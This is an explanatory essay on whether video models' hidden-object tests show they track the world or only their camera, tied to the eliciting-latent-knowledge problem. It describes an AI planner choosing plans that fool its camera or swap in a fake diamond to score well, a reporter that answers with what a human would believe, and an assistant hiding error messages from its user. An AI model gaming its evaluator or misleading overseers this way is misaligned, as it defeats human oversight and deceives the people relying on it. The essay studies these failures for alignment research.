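# From occlusion to sensor tampering: whether hidden-object tests show that a model tracks the world or its camera

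## Hidden objects, fooled cameras and the question between them

Object permanence is the expectation that a thing continues to exist while it is out of sight. Infants show it at about five months, and AI researchers now look for it in video models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of film to predict what comes next. In the usual test, an object is hidden, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen, and the testers check whether the model's prediction still includes it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe a common version with two films that are identical except that in one the ball never comes out again. The testers measure how far each film departs from the model's prediction, and if the film with the vanished ball departs further, they count that as a grasp of object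 permanence. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, check whether the model's internal prediction for the hidden patch of the picture resembles a scene with the object or one without it.

Suppose a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal in a vault. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one, so every frame still shows a diamond on a pedestal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use cases like this to pose a research problem: how to train a predictive model to report the theft even when the footage shows no sign of it.

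In both scenes the camera fails to show where an object is. A model that passes the ball test has retained some information about the ball through frames that did not show it. Is that any reason to think the same model would retain the truth about the diamond when every frame falsely shows it in place?

### Terms and symbols

The **world state** $w$ is how things are in the scene, whether or not any sensor shows it. It includes the ball's position even while the ball is behind the screen. An **observation** $o$ is what a sensor delivers at one moment, such as a video frame. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people judge an AI system on partial information. It links the two by a probability $P_O(o \mid w)$, the chance of getting observation $o$ when the world is in state $w$ (the paper writes $s$ for the state). Several world states can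 produce the same observation. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages from the user by redirecting them. A user who sees no error then cannot tell whether the installation failed or the assistant left the system untouched.

The **history** $h$ is everything the model has received so far, observations and actions both. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, build it up one step at a time:

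$$h_t = (h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each step extends the history with the latest action and the observation that followed it. The history includes actions because many of these models are used by a machine that acts, such as a robot arm. A plan, written $a$ without a subscript, is a sequence of actions that the machine has not yet taken.

A **predictor** is a model trained to forecast future observations, given the history and a plan. *DriftWorld* (2026), which presents a fast video predictor for robots, has the standard form. In the present notation it is:

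$$(o_{t+1}, \ldots, o_{t+T}) \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, a)$$

The model forecasts the $T$ frames on the left from the history and the plan of $T$ actions on the right. *DriftWorld* uses only the most recent frames of the history. The world state $w$ appears on neither side. Some predictors, including the one that Garrido and colleagues tested, forecast a compressed encoding of the coming frames instead of the pixels. That model consists of two networks, and Garrido and colleagues use "predictor" only for the network that takes encoded frames and fills in what is missing. Here the word covers the whole model.

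Between its input and its forecast the model computes a great many internal numbers. A **latent** $z$ is any internal variable of this sort:

$$z = \phi(h, a)$$

Here $\phi$ is the computation the trained network performs. Ni and colleagues write $z = \phi(h)$, which is enough for a film of a rolling ball because no actions are being planned. They note that some papers call $z$ a "latent state", a confusing term here because $z$ is a set of numbers inside a computer and $w$ is the vault. A latent can carry only the information about $w$ that the frames and actions provide. If two vaults differ but their histories and plans match exactly, $z$ is the same for both.

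Researchers use a **probe**, a small classifier trained to read one chosen fact from $z$, to find out what information a latent contains. To build one for the ball, they collect latents from many films, label each "ball present" or "ball absent" (which they know because they made the films), and train the classifier to predict the label. The method became established in research on language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to studies that tested whether features such as sentence length or syntactic category could be extracted from a network's activations. It warns that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

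The two opening scenes look like this in the notation:

| | Ball behind a screen | Picture in front of the lens |
|---|---|---|
| World state $w$ | The ball is behind the screen | The diamond is gone and a picture stands before the camera |
| Observation $o$ | A frame that shows the screen | A frame that shows a diamond on a pedestal |
| History $h$ | Frames of the ball rolling up to the screen and out of view | Frames of the vault so far, with the actions taken there |
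| Fact for a probe to read from $z$ | Whether the ball is there | Whether the diamond is there |

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set their problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and of moving parts, called actuators, that can lock, block or trap. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to coordinate the actuators against a clever burglar, so builds an AI system to do it.

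The system's central component is a predictor. It takes the video so far and a candidate plan, and outputs the video that the camera would deliver if the SmartVault carried out the plan. Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow (shut the door, open the trapdoor), but many are long runs of actuator movements whose purpose nobody could work out by reading them. A person can still watch the predicted video and say whether the outcome looks good. The designers collect these judgements and train a second model to imitate them, which lets them automatically give any predicted video a score $V$.

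After that comes a search. The system tries many plans, forecasts the video for each, scores the videos and carries out the winner:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; V\big(\hat{o}(h, a)\big)$$

where $\hat{o}(h, a)$ is the forecast video. With a good enough predictor and a thorough enough search, this ought to find defences that no human guard would have thought of.

The search may also find plans that fool the camera. A plan gets a high score if its forecast video shows the diamond on its pedestal. The SmartVault can produce such a video by keeping the burglar out, or by following a tangled sequence of actions that ends with a fake on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room. Because $V$ takes only the video as input, these plans score as well as keeping the burglar out. This requires no intent to deceive, since the search just ranks plans by their forecasts.

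Some working robotics systems already have the same structure. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a model that produces candidate action sequences for a simulated robot, each paired with a picture of the predicted result. In their main trials, a scoring rule compares four of these pictures, the robot carries out the first 16 actions paired with the highest-scoring picture, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a value estimate that the model produces, none of the scoring rules receives the simulator's true state or the eventual outcome. In a separate comparison, they restored the simulator to 48 recorded decision points and ran 16 candidates from each. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. Always choosing the candidate that turned out best would have succeeded 79.2% of the time, and the scores they tested recovered little of that difference. The trials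 involved tasks such as turning off a faucet and no camera tampering, yet a good-looking forecast was a weak guide to which attempt would work.

An obvious fix for the SmartVault is to add more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might get around all the sensors at once. They also dislike the prospect of the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They would rather get the information from the predictor itself. Their starting intuition is that a predictor that correctly forecasts the video from a doctored camera must in some sense "know" about the doctoring, because otherwise it could not forecast video that no longer shows the room.

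### Direct translator and human simulator

To extract that information, they add a **reporter**, a component trained to answer questions from the predictor's latents. In their design, it is a second output branch on the same network. The first branch turns the shared internal computation into video, and the reporter turns it into answers to questions in ordinary language. A probe does the same job for one fixed question.

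The designers train the reporter on examples in which humans have labeled what happened. In these examples, a weak AI system operates the SmartVault in ways simple enough for a human to follow from the video and the actions. The examples can include tampering if it is obvious. The designers hope the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that no human can follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this. The **direct translator** answers from what the predictor represents about the world. For illustration, they suppose that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, with one variable for what is at each point in space. The human's coarser picture of the world has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".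 The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives the matching value from the human's picture.

The **human simulator** takes only the video so far, the plan and the forecast video from the predictor, and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them. Lang and colleagues write $B$ for the belief about the world that a person forms from observations. In their notation, a human simulator reports what is likely under $B$, whatever the predictor's other latents contain.

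Suppose that under some plan a robber puts up a screen showing the diamond and leaves with the real one. Asked "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the direct translator answers "No", but the human simulator answers "Yes" because a person watching the forecast video would see a diamond. In a variant that Christiano and colleagues also consider, the screen later rips on camera. The person would then realise what had happened, so both reporters answer "No". If the robber never gets in, both answer "Yes". The reporters disagree only when the video and the actions would mislead a human. The training data leave out such cases, so training could produce either reporter.

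### What eliciting latent knowledge asks

**Eliciting latent knowledge** (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that its sensors do not show. In Christiano and colleagues' formulation, designers must supply a version of an ordinary model that also answers questions, takes about as much computing to train and run, and does its original task about as well. This version must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

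Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows" and instead list signs that a model knows something. In the diamond example, the question is about something definite in the world, and the right and wrong answers are far apart because the stone is either in the room or not. The missing diamond has effects that a camera could pick up, and people roughly understand those effects. The model has enough command of language to predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms. The diamond's location matters to how well the model forecasts, and some feature of the model's internal computation correlates reliably with that location and improves the forecasts. In the case at hand, that same feature is why the model forecasts better than it would if the wrong answer were true. If all of this holds and the model still answers that the diamond is safe, Christiano and colleagues count the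 training method as a failure. They do not claim that knowledge always requires every sign on the list.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the goal in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separating truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own picture of the world. The goal of ELK is honesty, since a model may not have the information to be truthful. Their example is a weather reporter, a system that answers questions from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and reads "no wind" from then on. If the system's reward depends on the actual weather, and it learns that the gauge has jammed, its best policy is to ignore that reading and estimate the wind from the other instruments or from what is usual for the place.

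Their vocabulary differs from the one above in two places. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", because the grader need not be human. They also use "latent" for a fact about the environment that somebody cannot observe, such as whether the sun was shining, so they count the missing diamond itself as latent. Under the definition $z = \phi(h, a)$, the diamond is part of $w$, and a latent is at most something in the model that represents it.

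ELK's requirement applies to the whole training method, but it also constrains the latents, because the reporter works only from them. Take one history $h$ and two plans. Under $a_1$ the SmartVault locks the door and the diamond stays. Under $a_2$ the diamond is replaced by a picture so exact that the forecast video is the same. A direct translator has to answer "Yes" for $\phi(h, a_1)$ and "No" for $\phi(h, a_2)$. The two latents therefore have to differ in a way that tracks whether the diamond is present across plans, including plans under which the picture does not match what is on the pedestal. Just any difference is not enough, because latents that only recorded the plan would differ too.

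## What occlusion tests measure and what they have found

Researchers test models for object permanence in three ways. They measure a model's surprise at an impossible event, examine the video it generates when a hidden object should reappear, or read its latents while the object is out of view. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, so it matters what passing each one would rule out.

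### Surprise, generated video and latents

The surprise test comes from research on infants. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen swung straight through where the box stood than when it stopped against the box, even though the raised screen hid the box both times. In the test with two films of a rolling ball, the model's prediction error replaces looking time. IntPhys-2019, a benchmark made of such pairs, gives a model a point when its error is higher for the impossible video, and guessing would score 50%.

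A model that used only the current frame would predict the same ending whether or not a ball had rolled behind the screen, so it would score at chance over a balanced set of videos. A high score rules out such a model. But testers measure the error when the ball fails to come out, which tells them little about the latents while the ball is hidden, and many things besides a missing object can raise the error. Xie and Alanwar showed filmed magic tricks to V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta in the same family as the one that Garrido and colleagues tested. Its error varied with the amount of motion in the picture and did not pick out the moments that human viewers had rated surprising.

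Testers can ask a video generator for a scene in which something blocks the view of an object and then moves away. If the object comes back looking the same, the model has not simply lost it, though it may have copied the object from an earlier frame. Copying fails if the object should have changed while hidden, as a burning match should come back shorter. Even then, a single right ending can be luck. *State World Models* (2026) therefore scores clips in pairs that differ in a hidden fact that determines how the scene should end. If both clips end the same way, at least one is wrong. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the model's latents may contain the right information even when the video doesn't show it.

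Reading the latents tests whether the model keeps information about the ball while the ball is hidden. If the readout detects the ball at every step, the information was not lost and then regained when the ball reappeared. This holds only if the readout is not biased towards "present", so much of the work in such an experiment goes into controls.

### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar built a test of this last kind, which they call a belief probe. Like the model that Garrido and colleagues tested, V-JEPA 2 has two networks. An encoder turns patches of video into lists of numbers, and a completion network fills in the numbers for patches the encoder did not receive.

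They render short scenes in which a ball rolls along a row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles drifting about above it. At a chosen frame the scene splits into two worlds. In one the ball rolls on, and in the other it vanishes. The two worlds match pixel for pixel except in the strip along which the ball would travel, and from that frame on Xie and Alanwar withhold the strip from the encoder. The model therefore gets exactly the same input in both worlds. The completion network fills in the strip, and they compare its answer $\hat z$ with two references, $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$, which the encoder produces when it receives the complete film of each world:

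$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

If $e$ is above zero, the answer is closer to the world with the ball. The score, P(present), is the share of the 60 scenes in which this happens. It is computed for every pair of frames, which gives one reading per 0.27 seconds. This stage only compares distances, without a trained classifier.

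A coin toss would give 0.5, but that is a poor yardstick for memory. A network without any memory would fill the strip with background, which lies nearer the empty world, and would score close to zero. So Xie and Alanwar repeat the test on scenes in which no ball ever appears, to see how far the readout leans towards "present" on its own. They also work out what a plain copy of the last visible view would score. For ViT-H, the middle one of three released sizes of V-JEPA 2, the results were:

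| P(present), by time since the ball was last visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Same scene, no ball ever drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Same scene, no ball ever drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

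The model loses track of the moving ball after a single step. In that step, the smallest model's score fell from 0.58 to 0.00 and the largest model's from 0.98 to 0.17, so greater size does not prevent the loss. The model does better with a stationary ball, but after the first quarter of a second a frozen copy of the last view would beat it there too.

The drop from 0.92 to 0.00 exaggerates the change in the underlying distance $e$, which moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, enough to cross the threshold. In scenes with no ball, $e$ was −0.094, and a gap between scenes with and without the ball remained at every step for the full 3.5 seconds. The completion network's output therefore retains some trace of the ball, but too little to change the result of the comparison.

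The result also depends on how the picture is masked. V-JEPA 2's pretraining hides about 90% of the picture, while the main test hides one strip. In another version, Xie and Alanwar followed the pretraining more closely by hiding a block ahead of the ball in every frame, along with a random 90% of the surroundings. ViT-H's score then stayed at 0.87 or above for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost the ball almost at once. They hypothesize that when the neighbouring patches are visible, the network uses them to fill the gap and makes little use of the past. Consistent with this, when they uncovered the strip for the last four frames, with the ball in it, only the reading right next to the uncovered frames rose, from 0.00 to 0.15. However, their own training experiments do not clearly support the hypothesis.

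These results all come from one renderer, with one ball rolling along one row. Xie and Alanwar have not run the two-world test on real footage of objects going behind others.

### Decodable, used and updated

Saying that a model "tracks" a hidden ball combines three findings that do not always occur together. The ball's presence is **decodable** if a probe can read it from the latents. The predictor **uses** this information if it affects the forecast. The model **updates** the information if it changes in step with what happens to the ball while the ball is out of sight.

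V-JEPA 2 shows how large the gap can be between the information a probe can decode from a model and the information the model uses. When the encoder receives the complete clip, a probe on its output detects the ball's presence with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball's radius is only four pixels, so the gap isn't caused by a failure to perceive the ball. In a harder test, an opaque box closes over the ball and then stays still or moves. From the encoder's output for the box alone, a probe can tell with 91 to 100% accuracy whether there is a ball inside, for the full 3.5 seconds after the box closes. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames that show the ball, so the probe's accuracy shows that the information is available within one clip, not that the model has a memory that would outlast it.

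The completion network receives all of that but uses almost none of it. In matched scenes, where the moving box opens again and the network must fill in the inside, Xie and Alanwar got a P(present) of 0.05 after half a second and 0.00 after two seconds. For a stationary box, the score never rose above 0.17. They had used a trained probe on the encoder and a distance comparison on the completion network. To check that this difference did not explain the result, they ran the encoder's probe on the completion network's output. It detected a ball in 2% of scenes at half a second and in none after that.

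A new probe, trained on the completion network's forecast, could tell scenes with a boxed ball from control scenes at least 99% of the time, so the forecast does contain a record that a ball went in. But that record does not look like the encoder's output for a visible ball, and any program that read the forecast as if it were encoder output would find an empty box. Someone who ran only the new probe would report near-perfect object permanence, even though the model does not forecast a ball.

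Decodability also depends on how powerful the probe is. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes*, studied FloWM, a model that watches sliding blocks in a room through a moving camera. Its memory is a map of the floor seen from above, a grid of cells with 256 learned features each. The model receives 70 frames, and then only the camera's movements for another 70 steps. A simple linear probe that looked at one cell at a time found 66% of the blocks outside the camera's view. A convolutional network that looked at the whole grid found 89%. That second probe had about 7 million parameters, more than half as many as FloWM itself. For blocks in view the two probes agreed to within a percentage point. So for the hidden blocks some of the work of locating them was going on in the probe, and it would be a mistake to credit all 89% to the memory. (The probes differ both in how much of the grid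 they cover and in how complex they are, so the experiment can't say which of the two made the difference.)

FloWM is also a clear example of updating, because its designers built the updating in. It keeps five copies of the grid and shifts each at its own fixed velocity. One copy stays still and the others move one cell per step in each of the four directions, so the features of a hidden block travel with it. This works for motion that the five velocities cover. McMillen and Yilmaz then made videos with more varied motion. The released model located 73% of the hidden blocks that moved in the built-in ways in these videos, and about 4% of those that moved diagonally. Fine-tuning on the new videos raised the diagonal figure only to 11%. The memory presumably still held features for those blocks, but it was moving them to the wrong places.

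Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a model from NVIDIA, uses earlier video of a ball that is now hidden, but apparently does not update the ball's location when its box moves. The model predicts video piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, and assigns a probability to each piece. Xie and Alanwar used these probabilities to measure how much more likely the model rated a ball in the opened box after one had gone in than in control scenes. For a box that stayed put, the difference was 20.7 nats (units of natural logarithm) after about one second and 18.7 after two, and it was positive in 97% and 87% of scenes, respectively. For a box that moved with the ball inside, the differences were −2.7 and −10.3 nats.

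That comparison depended on the choice of control. The moving box also looked like a success, at +20.1 nats, when the control was a box that had never held a ball. The advantage disappeared when the control instead showed a ball rolling along the same row and leaving the picture just as the box closed. The model had picked up that there was a ball somewhere, and the first control gave no way to distinguish this from picking up that the ball was in the box.

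The shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them, tests the same ability in its purest form, because knowing where the ball was last visible doesn't help at the end. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model that tracks the ball inside its own network, whereas earlier systems wrote out the cup's path in words or called an external tracking program. A network can evidently learn to update the location of an object it can't see.

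### What extra training installs

Xie and Alanwar then trained the missing belief into V-JEPA 2 by giving the completion network 3,000 more training steps on computer-generated scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. The network had to fill in the inside of the box after it opened. P(present) rose to 1.00 for every hiding time up to 2.93 seconds, whether or not the box moved, and both controls stayed at 0.02 or below. The perfect score is not very surprising, since the training and test scenes came from the same renderer. With natural video as the background, P(present) was 0.85 to 0.97.

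One test uncovered the strip for the last four frames to show that it was empty. If a model used this evidence, its confidence about the earlier steps should fall, but the trained network still scored 0.65 to 1.00 for the first 1.6 seconds. A different version, which Xie and Alanwar trained on natural video with patches hidden from a random moment onward, dropped to 0.05 within 0.8 seconds when the strip was shown to be empty. The test is imperfect, because a ball that is missing at the end may well have been there for part of the time. Still, another version that they trained on film of real hands scored 0.80 or more throughout the gap.

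Training has this effect because no ball in the training scenes ceases to exist while out of sight. A ball enters the box, misses it, leaves the picture or never appears. A network can therefore fill in every box correctly with the rule "if it went in, it is in there", and no training example penalises it for ignoring an empty place later on. Xie and Alanwar call the result a prior, an assumption that the network brings to a scene regardless of what the scene later shows.

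The same 3,000 steps also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys-2019 from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether better permanence explained the gain, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions with the same renderer but without the task of filling in the box. Objects moved normally in the first version and stayed still in the second. In the third, every object jumped to a random place in each frame, so no object persisted from one frame to the next. They scored IntPhys by two rules, one that gives the model two frames of context and one that takes the lowest error over several lengths of context.

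| Extra training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error | P(present), moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

Training on scenes where nothing moves works as well as training on moving objects under the two-frame rule, although it leaves the model with almost no expectation that a hidden moving ball is still there. Training on randomly jumping objects works about as well as training on still scenes under the other rule. All three versions beat the original model by either rule, yet none expects a ball in a closed box to still be there. The IntPhys gains in these models therefore don't come from the belief that the probe measures. Part of the gain is probably familiarity with computer-made scenes. A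 model trained on jumping objects may also find an impossible jump less surprising, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to permanence. The belief probe has a weakness too, because the version trained on randomly jumping objects scored at least 0.88 on a hidden stationary ball. A network could score that high on this part of the test by copying, without having learned that things persist.

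The coin experiment shows a different kind of shortcut. Xie and Alanwar took footage of real hands opening and closing and made three versions of it. In the first, a coin added to the open palm is still there when the hand closes. In the second, the coin disappears 0.8 seconds before the hand closes, and in the third there is never a coin. The reopened hand should contain a coin only in the first version. A network trained without the second version scored 0.75 when the coin was in the hand and 1.00 when it had disappeared. It had learned to predict a coin whenever the hand had held one earlier. In an ordinary test, which uses only the first and third versions, this rule would have looked like object permanence.

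Adding the missing version to the training data, training the encoder as well and mixing in box scenes removed the shortcut. The scores became 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 on held-out clips (eight events), and 0.75 to 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 on clips of two people whose hands had not appeared in training (four events). With so few events, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The final training recipe improved the model's belief about hidden coins but lowered its IntPhys score to 27.2% in one run and 30.6% in another, both well below chance.

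### When the hidden thing changes

A model needs to update very little to track a hidden ball rolling at constant speed. Three benchmarks from 2026 require more updating because the object keeps changing while the camera cannot see it.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) presents STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks. Each starts with a picture and an instruction that sets off a process, such as water pouring into a glass or a tyre inflating. Partway through, something blocks the view, the light goes off or the camera turns away. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that can answer questions about video, then runs five automatic checks on each clip. Two check whether the process started and whether the view was blocked, and clips that fail either are excluded. The other three check whether the process progressed while out of sight, whether it obeyed physics, and whether the scene stayed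 coherent. To succeed, a clip must pass all five.

Google's Veo 3 succeeded in 8.7% of cases and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro in 8.1%. The four models with a steerable camera succeeded in none. When models failed, the process usually stopped. An air mattress with an open valve deflates in full view, but stops deflating when the model is instructed to turn off the light. In the blog version of *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a cereal box blocks the view of a cup, and the cup is empty again when it reappears.

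With nothing in the way, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro moved the process forward in 84.6% of clips and got everything right in 46.2%. For the blocked view, Ma and colleagues report averages of 17.4% and 12.4%. These averages don't match the figures they list for each model, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large either way. The models can evidently draw a mattress going flat, but they mostly fail to continue the process through frames that don't show it.

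WRBench, from *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), hides objects by moving the camera. In one example, a cat on the bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. The researchers generated 9,600 videos with 23 models, but only 2,073 could be used for the main question, because in the rest the object never left the view, never came back or came back too garbled to judge. Some of the models with the best-looking video rarely produced usable clips. Only 3.3% of Kling v2.6's clips showed a usable return, since the model tended to keep the object in view. The figure was 73% for Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene.

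Models that brought a hidden object back did not always show it in the right state. Another AI model answered fixed yes-or-no questions about each clip, and the score is the average probability it gave to the right answers. The three models with the most usable clips scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on the object's state after its return. Making the model bigger did not help in the Wan family, where the score was 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 14 billion. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to bring an object back in the state it was in when it disappeared. Scores were lower for events that changed an object in place, by folding it or tipping it over, than for events that moved it somewhere else. Gen3C scored 0.56 on the first kind and 0.71 on the second. This gap makes sense for a model that relies on a stored record of where surfaces were, because the record doesn't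 include later changes.

*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes film of what really happened, which the other two benchmarks lack. Its 360 clips, 196 rendered and 164 shot with a real camera, each show an object in the middle of some process, then a stretch without it, then its return. Ten models generated the same sequence from the first frame. One measure is how reliably a separate image model recognises the object in the frames after its return, weighted by that model's confidence. The best score was 0.58 out of 1. LTX-Video scored 0.33, about level with several models that do turn the camera, but it barely moved the camera, so the object often never left the picture. It scored high on consistency for the same reason. A low score on the recognition measure is evidence of poor memory, but a high score shows only that the right kind of object is present, whatever its state.

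*World Observer* (2026) objects that all three benchmarks rely on an AI model to rate whether a reappearance looks natural, and that such a model cannot verify where the object went while it was hidden. The objection is partly fair, though Chen and colleagues also compare the generated frames with real ones. In STEVO-Bench, the automatic check on progress agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another (75%). But the annotators watched the same generated clips and had no better way than the AI model to know where the object should have been. This problem is mild for a cat that is either on the bed or not, but serious for a crowd of people walking about.

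*World Observer* also names a few systems designed to keep updating hidden objects over time, including LiveWorld, which simulates events out of view. LiveWorld, one of the 23 models in WRBench, scored 0.60 on the object's state after it came back into view, in the same range as models with no such mechanism.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, use human raters instead of AI judges. They wrote 150 small programs that generate animated scenes, 90 about permanence and 60 about solidity, the fact that objects do not pass through each other. Each program produced 10,000 training examples and two more scenes for a 300-question test. A model sees the first half of a scene and generates the rest. Twenty raters compared the results of 14 models in pairs, without knowing which model had made which, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into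 Elo ratings, as used in chess, with an average of 1,500.

They also trained their own model on the examples, starting from a different, later Cosmos model than the one that lost the ball in the moving box. It came third with 1,680, behind two commercial systems tied at 1,724. It was the best of the models that directly continue a given clip, and the next best of these reached 1,457. In one scene, three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front cup, and the turntable makes half a turn. The trained model lifted the cup now at the back and revealed the ball. Seedance 2.5, a commercial system, turned the table correctly but then lifted the wrong cup, the one now at the front.

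Training can apparently produce updating in a case where the earlier Cosmos model failed, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. The ratings are based on only 361 comparisons, and raters judged permanence together with two other criteria. An Elo rating also measures which model people preferred, not how often it was right. The test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training scenes, so it is unclear how well the skill would carry over to other footage.

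### What a clean pass would establish

No model has yet passed a test that is free of all these problems. Such a test could use two histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in exactly the same frame, which shows a screen and nothing else. In $h$, a ball rolled behind the screen and stayed there. In $h'$, there was also a ball, but it left the picture, so a vague expectation of a ball somewhere would not be enough to pass. A small probe should be able to tell $\phi(h)$ from $\phi(h')$ across many scenes unlike those in training, including some in which the ball moves or changes while it is out of sight. The model should also forecast that raising the screen will reveal a ball in $h$ but not in $h'$.

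Write $b$ for whether the ball is behind the screen. The probe's success would then mean that

$$I(z ; b \mid o_t) > 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, someone who already has the current frame $o_t$ would learn something more about the ball from the latent $z$. The extra information might concern the ball itself or only the frames in which it will reappear. Either way it must have come from earlier in the history, because the two current frames are identical, and so the latent carries more than the current frame does.

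## Two things a latent could encode when it passes

Even a model that passed the clean test, with two histories that end in the same frame, would be some way from the vault. The argument that its latents would also hold the truth about a diamond that the camera falsely shows in place needs three premises:

1. While the ball is out of sight, the latent carries information that the current frame lacks.
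2. That information is about the ball.
3. What holds when a screen blocks the view also holds when someone fools the camera.

A clean pass means that the latent carries the extra information, but that information could be about the world or only about the coming camera frames. If the latent encodes only a forecast of those frames, then even if this ability transferred perfectly from occlusion to tampering, the latent would encode a correct forecast of frames with a diamond in them and no information about the theft.

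Researchers often treat a model's memory of a hidden object as memory of the world. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, ranks the evidence for claims about the world in four levels, from plausible output to usefulness in decisions. For models that infer facts from video, it places tracking a state across occlusion at the third level, "consistent world state". *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) uses occlusion tests more modestly, to expose models that encode little beyond the current frame.

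Wu and colleagues are more cautious in their definitions than in their table of levels. They distinguish the world state from the state a model represents and say that the two are in general not equal. Their criterion for whether a generated video is consistent with the world requires only that at least one permissible course of events, filmed by some camera, could have produced the frames. Frames that show a diamond on a pedestal meet this criterion whether the camera filmed a real diamond or a picture of one.

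### The world hypothesis and the camera hypothesis

Put an object behind a curtain that will lift at a known moment. Let $D$ be the event that the object is there when the curtain lifts, and $S$ the event that the camera shows it at that moment. If the machine has a plan of action, count the plan as part of the history $h$. There are then two probabilities that a latent might encode:

$$W(h) = P(D \mid h) \qquad\qquad C(h) = P(S \mid h)$$

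The latent could encode $W$, the probability that the object is there (the **world hypothesis**), or $C$, the probability that the camera will show it (the **camera hypothesis**).

"Encodes" must mean that a small probe can read the number from the latent across a wide range of histories. Under a looser definition, both hypotheses would be trivially true of many video generators. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) points out that these models often have no separate state, and that the whole sequence of past frames serves as the state instead. A complete record of the history determines both $W$ and $C$. A network could also encode $W$ in one latent and $C$ in another, so the hypotheses concern only the latent that the probe reads.

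Because $W$ and $C$ are both functions of the history, no test that gives the model identical histories can separate them. The main test by Xie and Alanwar gives the model the same history whether the ball then rolls on or vanishes, so the latent, $W$ and $C$ are also the same in both cases. The test can show whether the model expects a ball, but not whether that expectation is about the ball or the next picture of it.

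The clean test does use different histories, but $W$ and $C$ rise and fall together in them. Both are high if the ball stayed behind the screen and low if it left. In general, the difference between the two is:

$$C(h) - W(h) = P(S \text{ and not } D \mid h) \; - \; P(D \text{ and not } S \mid h)$$

The first term on the right is the chance that the camera shows an object that isn't there, and the second is the chance that it misses one that is. Both are zero if the camera is accurate and the curtain lifts. To separate the hypotheses, we need histories in which the difference between $C$ and $W$ is nonzero and doesn't follow a fixed rule. If a faulty camera lost one frame in twenty at random, $C$ would be $0.95\,W$ in every history, and a probe could fit either number by rescaling the other.

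### A curtain, a picture and some invented numbers

In one history, a diamond was put behind the curtain, and the chance that someone has since stolen it is 0.1. The camera works properly, so it will show the diamond if and only if it is there. In another history, the last few frames show a hand moving a photograph of the diamond up to the lens. People who do that are usually thieves, so the chance of theft is, say, 0.8. The photograph stays in place, so the camera will almost certainly show a diamond.

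| | Curtain only | Picture before the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $W$, the diamond is there | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| $C$, the camera will show it | 0.9 | about 1 |
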